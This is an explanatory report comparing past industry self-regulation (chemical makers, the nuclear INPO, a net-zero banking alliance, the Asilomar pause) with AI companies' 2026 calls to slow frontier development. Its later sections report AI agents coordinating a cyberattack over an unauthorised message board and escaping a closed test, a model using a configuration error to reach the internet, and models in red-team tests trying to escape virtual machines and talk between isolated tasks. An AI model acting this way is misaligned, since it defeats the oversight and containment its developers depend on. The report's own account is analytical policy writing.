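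After Bhopal, chemical companies told much the same story as the nuclear utilities, that one company's accident hurts the whole industry, but the utilities backed theirs far more strongly. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in detail, because it was considering them as a model for the oil industry.

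INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took a team of about 20 people five or six weeks, including two on site. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. INPO matched industry salaries so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

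It graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The grades were common knowledge among the chief executives, but the public never saw them. A shared account can therefore put pressure on companies without being public, provided that the right people hear it together.

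Utilities also faced financial pressure. They insured their plants through a mutual company, which charged less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance, and none had left.

INPO also reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could close a plant and which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From December 1984, INPO's inspectors found widespread failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the regulator ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case established INPO's authority, but only in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

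The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO with helping make plants safer. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But every utility belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the regulator or better equipment may explain some of the improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that the industry pays for its work. The arrangement has lasted, though, and in May 2026 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a national safety report that it had prepared jointly with INPO.

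Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, as King and Lenox point out, which gave the utilities an advantage that AI companies lack. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but it was unlikely to lose customers to the utility whose engineers had found the fault.

### Banks and net zero

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with United Nations backing. Banks decide which projects get money, so the idea was that together they could steer the economy away from fossil fuels. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. They had 18 months to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner, and four years to have an outside body check them. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily.

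In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez tested whether members kept their pledges. They call the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, although it had little power to penalize a member that missed its targets. Their main data cover nearly all lending by euro-area banks to euro-area companies. Of 331 banking groups, 34 had joined the alliance.

The researchers had to separate the banks' choices from changes in demand for loans. Suppose a member's lending to oil companies falls by 3% while its other lending grows by 2%, a gap of 5 percentage points. If banks outside the alliance show the same gap, the cause is probably something that affects all banks, such as oil companies wanting fewer loans. So the researchers treated only the difference between members' and non-members' gaps as the pledge's effect. In some versions of the analysis, they also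 compared members' and non-members' loans to the same company.

They found no extra gap. The margin of error rules out an effect larger than 2.6% in the sectors that banks had promised to decarbonise. Members did not charge polluters higher interest or expand their lending to renewable power projects faster than other banks did. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut emissions. But members' ratings for environmental and social responsibility rose by more than half a notch on average after they joined.

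As in chemicals, the member banks were larger and dirtier than the rest. They had average assets of €446 billion, compared with around €30 billion for other banks, and devoted about three times as large a share of their global lending to mining, including oil and gas extraction.

In a January 2024 version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues report that member banks reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but no more than other banks did. Without that comparison, the reduction could have been mistaken for an effect of the pledge.

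The alliance was only three years old when the study appeared, so banks had little time to change long-standing relationships. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) provides some contrary evidence from interviews with 644 bank executives in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices, and their customers were more likely to make green investments. But this is a correlation, and banks that were already greener may have been more willing to sign.

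Some American banks had threatened to leave in 2022, when a UN campaign connected with the alliance set strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. They stayed until the politics changed. ESG Dive (2025) gives the sequence:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to early January 2025 | Six of the largest US banks leave, shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave |
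| April 2025 | The alliance drops its rule that targets must aim to limit warming to 1.5°C |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| October 2025 | The remaining members vote to close the alliance |

Profit's *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) adds that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The departures came in clusters, as they would if each bank had stayed partly because the others did. But the American banks faced the same political threat at the same time, so each might have left regardless of what the others did. Either way, the alliance could have collapsed without members changing their private views on climate change.

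The alliance's end may have had little effect on lending, since membership had not measurably changed lending in the first place. According to TerraDaily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025*, campaign groups found that 65 large banks provided $906 billion to fossil fuel companies that year, 8% more than in 2024. Banks' public targets have clearly weakened. The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, a study of 36 large banks by a research centre at the London School of Economics, found that their climate ambitions had declined over three years and that some had cancelled commitments.

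### The pause on recombinant DNA

None of these industries promised to stop doing something profitable, but molecular biologists did stop a promising line of research in 1974. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues, including James Watson, published an open letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to pause some experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

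The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California, where roughly 150 scientists replaced the general pause with rules for safer work. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two main principles: scientists should build containment into an experiment's design and match it to the estimated risk.

Several things made the pause easy to keep. It was short and was due to end with a conference. It covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Biologists could continue most of their other work. The field was small enough for its leading figures to meet in one room, and the people asking for restraint were among those best placed to do the experiments.

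Scientists also had little to gain by cheating, because they build their careers on published results and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach. By contrast, a company can profit from an AI model without disclosing how or when the model was trained. The evidence of scientists' compliance is limited, however, because nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 and an unpublished breach could have gone unnoticed.

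Fear of outside control also helped. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that scientists feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field. After Asilomar, the norm no longer depended on goodwill alone. *Pathogen Security* explains that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines covering all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received federal money for it.

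*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would delay progress against cancer and that researchers should accept some risk. Commercial pressure came later, since hardly anyone was selling products made with the technique in 1974. By 1982, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the biotechnology company Biogen was negotiating with the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to grow engineered organisms at 100 times the scale the city allowed. The limit Biogen faced was a local law rather than a norm among colleagues.

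### Where AI companies stand

The four cases differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show how much each condition matters. They do show which conditions were present when pledges worked:

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Banking | Recombinant DNA | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Self-assessment at first | Peer inspection every two years | Self-reporting, with outside checks on targets | None, but publication would expose breaches | Mostly self-reporting, with some outside testing |
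| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Poor grades, higher premiums, closure by the regulator | Removal for failing to report | Colleagues' disapproval, then funding rules | Bad publicity, and fines of up to $1 million in California |
| Number involved | About 180 companies | 26 utilities | Nearly 150 banks | One small research field | A handful at the frontier |
| Shared liability | Reputation | Reputation and a mutual insurer | Little | Threat of laws covering the whole field | Reputation and threat of regulation |
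| Profit at stake | Cost of cleaner plants | Cost of repairs, with little competition | Income from large borrowers | Very little at first | Possible loss of a lead in a huge market |
| Result | No fall in pollution, but fewer accidents | Better safety record | No measurable change in lending | The pause held | Mixed, with no comparison group |

Of the three earlier groups, the nuclear utilities are closest in number to AI developers, which should make it easier for the developers to watch one another. The developers' monitoring and sanctions more closely resemble those of Responsible Care in the 1990s, and they have more profit at stake than any of the earlier groups had when it made its pledge.

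Chemicals and nuclear power offer the most useful comparison for judging shared narratives. Both industries had a frightening accident and came to believe that one company's failure would hurt them all. Only the utilities added inspections, grades, insurance and a regulator, and only they have a strong overall record. The belief was therefore not enough by itself, but it may have been necessary, because the utilities had to accept it before they would pay for INPO and let competitors' engineers into their control rooms. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly writes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks, and often on third parties to carry them out.

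AI companies would find parts of the nuclear model hard to copy. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected the oil industry to have similar trouble, because oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do and might not want rivals' inspectors to see it. OpenAI would have at least as much reason to keep Anthropic's engineers away from its training methods. Independent evaluators with lasting access could avoid that problem. Oil executives also wanted assurance that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims, and the banks' experience suggests the worry is reasonable. Amodei sees a similar legal obstacle for AI companies.

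A regulator also has to be willing to use its power. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

Even a determined American regulator could not oversee every frontier AI developer. All 26 nuclear utilities answered to the same commission, so none had to worry that a competitor outside the commission's authority would keep operating to lower standards. American AI companies do worry that Chinese developers will do this, and an inspection scheme that covered only the United States would not remove that worry.

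## The calls to slow down in 2026 and what companies then did

In the late summer of 2026, the leaders of several American AI companies stopped explaining why they had to keep up with one another and began saying that everyone should slow down. This resembles an unplanned experiment, because anyone can compare what the companies did before and after the story changed. However, there is no control group, and the dangers, the politics and the leaders' own opinions were changing in the same weeks. The order of events still rules out some explanations. For example, a company that slowed down in August was not responding to a story that took hold in September.

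### What alarmed the companies

AI was by then doing a growing share of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports figures on this that OpenAI published on 6 September. The company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives recursive self-improvement as one of two reasons for slowing down. He thinks that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

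His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models at around the same time, but only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, much as the nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island.

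On the day OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist warned in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI to try to do what people would consider right. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety thresholds. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same title, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years. He also thinks that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models, reading the reasoning they write out, is becoming less effective.

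Pachocki still used a version of the race narrative. His main argument for building more capable models was that people would need them to defend against other people's AI. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before he published.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Musk quoted it an hour later and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

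Some of this repeated earlier statements. Besides the remarks Hassabis and Amodei made in January, Anthropic had written by June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The replies of 12 September came closer to creating common knowledge than those statements did, because each leader responded to the same text in front of the others, their investors and their employees.

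This shared knowledge was vague, however. The replies included no limit on the pace of development, date or condition for stopping, and Musk's three words are compatible with almost anything SpaceXAI might do next. The replies probably made each company slightly more confident that the others would slow down, but a leader who meant to keep racing could have posted the same thing.

Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, thought the moment could change how the industry measures success. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) quote him comparing AI companies with airlines, which people judge by whether their planes arrive on time and don't crash. If customers and investors judged AI developers that way, a careful company would have less to lose by slowing down. Huamani and Chan also note that the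 leading companies could have slowed down at any time, but they depend on mutual restraint because competition has driven much of their progress, and the White House does not want to lose its edge over China.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access check that a company keeps its safety commitments | Each company alone |
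| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, including ways to verify them | Governments |

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how training goes wrong. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

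Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made the same commitment by 16 September. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Their job would include testing finished models, examining how a company trains them and reporting incidents.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports him. But evaluators could help even without penalties if the companies let them publish their findings. Those findings could give companies the early warning about rivals that makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's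 model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlines a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Under the last principle, pacing, the government could stop models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

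### Why a shared story is legally safer than an agreement

The second step needs government help because competition law may forbid companies from taking it alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, regardless of the reasons for them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

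Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers would first have to accept the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government did not.

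How much risk a company runs depends on how the pause comes about. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others then stop work on similar models:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
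| Each company has its own contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High |

A chief executive can therefore say in public that the industry should slow down, and then slow down, with little legal risk. Agreeing on the terms with rivals would be much riskier. This gives companies a reason to use stories where other industries might use contracts. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. The law thus discourages companies from making their public calls to slow down credible.

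Public statements also carry legal risk. Anthropic's offer in June depended on what other companies did, and the heads of three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. If all four companies had then delayed training by the same amount, a plaintiff could have argued that their public statements amounted to an agreement. Embedded evaluators look safer because each company can invite them in separately, but the risk would grow if one company's test results obliged another to stop.

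Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. He wrote in June that no such law seemed imminent. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, which could at least clarify how they would treat a pause. Felstead does not want to give AI companies a general exemption from antitrust law.

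Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. The economic basis for their suspicion is that companies that agree to release fewer products can usually charge more for the ones they already sell, whether or not they also worry about safety.

### The counter-story

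Opponents of a slowdown described the calls for one as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. On 12 September, David Sacks dared the companies to slow down voluntarily and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

The charge that Anthropic was trying to use regulation to lock in its dominance predates the call to slow down. In June, Amodei proposed that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would make this charge. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugmakers could never enter the market.

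Strict testing could well have that effect, because a rich company can afford it more easily than a small one. But parts of Amodei's November outline would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. The proposed waiting period would also apply to companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic. This makes capture a less convincing explanation of the outline, though Anthropic loses nothing by publishing proposals that Congress may never pass.

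On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House offered as an alternative to regulation. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu describes a one-page, deliberately light-touch text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

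The accord's signatories and their audience could interpret it differently. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests that they needed no further rules. The accord did quickly spread the idea of using outside evaluators, which six companies had endorsed 17 days after Amodei's essay. But the accord is a moral obligation, and a company that ignores it pays no fine. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness.

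Trump also signed an order that day requiring the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and he asked Congress to write the term into law. The label experiments suggest that the effect of this change is hard to predict. Many researchers fear superintelligence and some companies promise it to their investors, so the new name could reinforce either the fear or the promise.

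The call to slow down also drew a different response in China. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on Pachocki's essay whose title urges readers not to let Silicon Valley's talk of braking frighten them, calls such talk an asymmetric brake. It argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards would turn the current ranking of companies into law. It also finds a contradiction in Pachocki's position, arguing that someone who says both that his own company must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will only ever act on the first.

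This applies the charge of regulatory capture to countries. It is one commentator's opinion, not evidence of what Chinese companies or officials planned to do. But it fits Baliga and Sjöström's point that listeners learn nothing from a call for calm if the speaker would have made it anyway.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, doubts that slogans will slow development. She would give the question to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

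### What the companies did

The companies' actions form a clearer record than their statements:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Likely cost to the company | Whether a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | Modest, since it released the model on 3 September | Not directly |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Moderate, since smaller runs continued | Anthropic announced a delay in November |
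| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Low | OpenAI did within four days |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Very low | All signed together |
| September to October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again | Moderate or high, depending on its length | Anthropic announced a delay in November |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Part of any lead it has | Too early to tell |
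| 30 November | Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Slower research after each new model | Too early to tell |

OpenAI took its first costly steps to slow down before the shared narrative changed. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success at tasks, on its latest models for two weeks (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). The largest planned run of this kind remained on hold.

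OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing work on Astra: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. This is a rare sign that a voluntary framework helped slow a company down. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after slowing work on it, and began training a stronger model only ten days after announcing the pause. Better safeguards might have justified both decisions.

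In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 23 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline training environment and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models looked for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Reuters reports that the work also led OpenAI to disclose a flaw in widely used software.

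Anthropic's delay came later and was not prompted by an accident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and most general stage of training a model, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators and had paused some launches.

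There is much less evidence about Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. All three signed the accord, and the leaders of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had endorsed Amodei's essay, but neither endorsement specified a delay. Any of the three companies could have slowed down without announcing it, but without an announcement their rivals could not rely on their restraint.

The companies were also expanding. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant, while it sought new private funding. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was very worried but not worried enough to delay the share sale. The sale went ahead, and Amodei revealed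 the training delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to affect how much Anthropic raised.

Alex Bores's charge that technology companies lobby against what they say in public is harder to assess. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would continue to support state laws that strengthened AI safety, according to Huamani. Testing Bores's charge would require comparing such statements with what each company's lobbyists asked for in private meetings and in the wording of bills, because a company can sincerely support a law in principle while paying lobbyists to weaken its clauses.

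### How much time the delay buys

Amodei compared the six-week delay with the gap between companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length.

The group uses a model that projects when AI will reach milestones under different policies. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Staff can presumably still improve their methods and experiment with existing models, so they lose little of the progress that leads to later systems. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

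A waiting period has a larger effect because it repeats with every new model. The group's median projections for two milestones are:

| Policy | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain and depend on generous assumptions. The longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The shorter wait would have to stay in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

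Amodei's assessment and Lifland's can both be right, because a company may lose customers through a delay that does little to postpone the danger. But they are in some tension, since if Anthropic's research is only a few days behind where it would have been, the company has given up less than six weeks of its technical lead. Even the longest of these projected delays is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

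The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so the group concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

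Under the group's plan, the United States would signal that it is serious by giving up some of its lead before China had agreed to anything. That might convince a Chinese reader who regards talk of slowing down as a trick. Amodei rejects this kind of unilateral pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two sides also disagree about how long alignment will take. A domestic slowdown might be enough if researchers needed only a year or two, but the AI Futures Project doubts that they are so close.

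### Why the companies acted

The Hugging Face attack best explains what OpenAI did in August. The company cited it, the pause came within weeks of it, and the second pause followed another security failure. These events can explain the pauses without any change in the public story. On 18 August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". If OpenAI had been putting off a pause only because it expected its rivals to race, it would not have paused before they did.

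The attack explains Anthropic's delay less well, because Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay. But he had named the attack in September as a reason for slowing down, so it could have changed his intentions and therefore the company's plans. In that case the delay would be evidence that a leader's private convictions influence what a company does, rather than that a shared story does.

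Companies also feared regulation throughout. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reports the August pause alongside Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of action in the Senate. By September, Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal and legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session, so companies had good reason to offer something milder. If this fear were the only cause, restraint should have weakened after the accord, when the White House accepted self-regulation, but Anthropic's delay came two months later. By then Democrats were about to gain power in Washington and were calling for new restrictions, so the threat of regulation may have returned.

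Public opinion probably influenced companies mainly through politicians. Data centres were unpopular, and most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. This gave companies a reason to look careful, which would explain the endorsements and the accord better than it would explain a security overhaul inside OpenAI. It could also explain the promise to let in outside evaluators, because voters can easily understand it.

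OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators within four days, and four more companies endorsed outside evaluators before the end of the month. No accident or law forced them to choose that measure then, and Amodei's essay had just made it the standard of responsible behaviour. So the shared story plausibly affected which safety measure the companies adopted and how quickly. But the measure places little burden on companies, and a president was at the table with the accord's signatories.

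The timing suggests that the story played a smaller role in the expensive steps. OpenAI's first pause came before it, and OpenAI's second had an obvious cause of its own. Anthropic's delay came after it, but Anthropic acted alone and did not say it was relying on rivals to slow down too. The new story may still have made the delay easier to justify to investors. A year earlier, they might have taken a postponed training run as a sign of trouble, but by November a chief executive could present one as leadership.

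Anthropic's rivals now have at least six weeks to respond. They could use the time to catch up or pull ahead, as Karnofsky expected some companies to do if Anthropic paused. If one of them instead postponed a comparable run, and no accident or legal threat explained the delay, it would be the first time a frontier developer had followed another in costly restraint.
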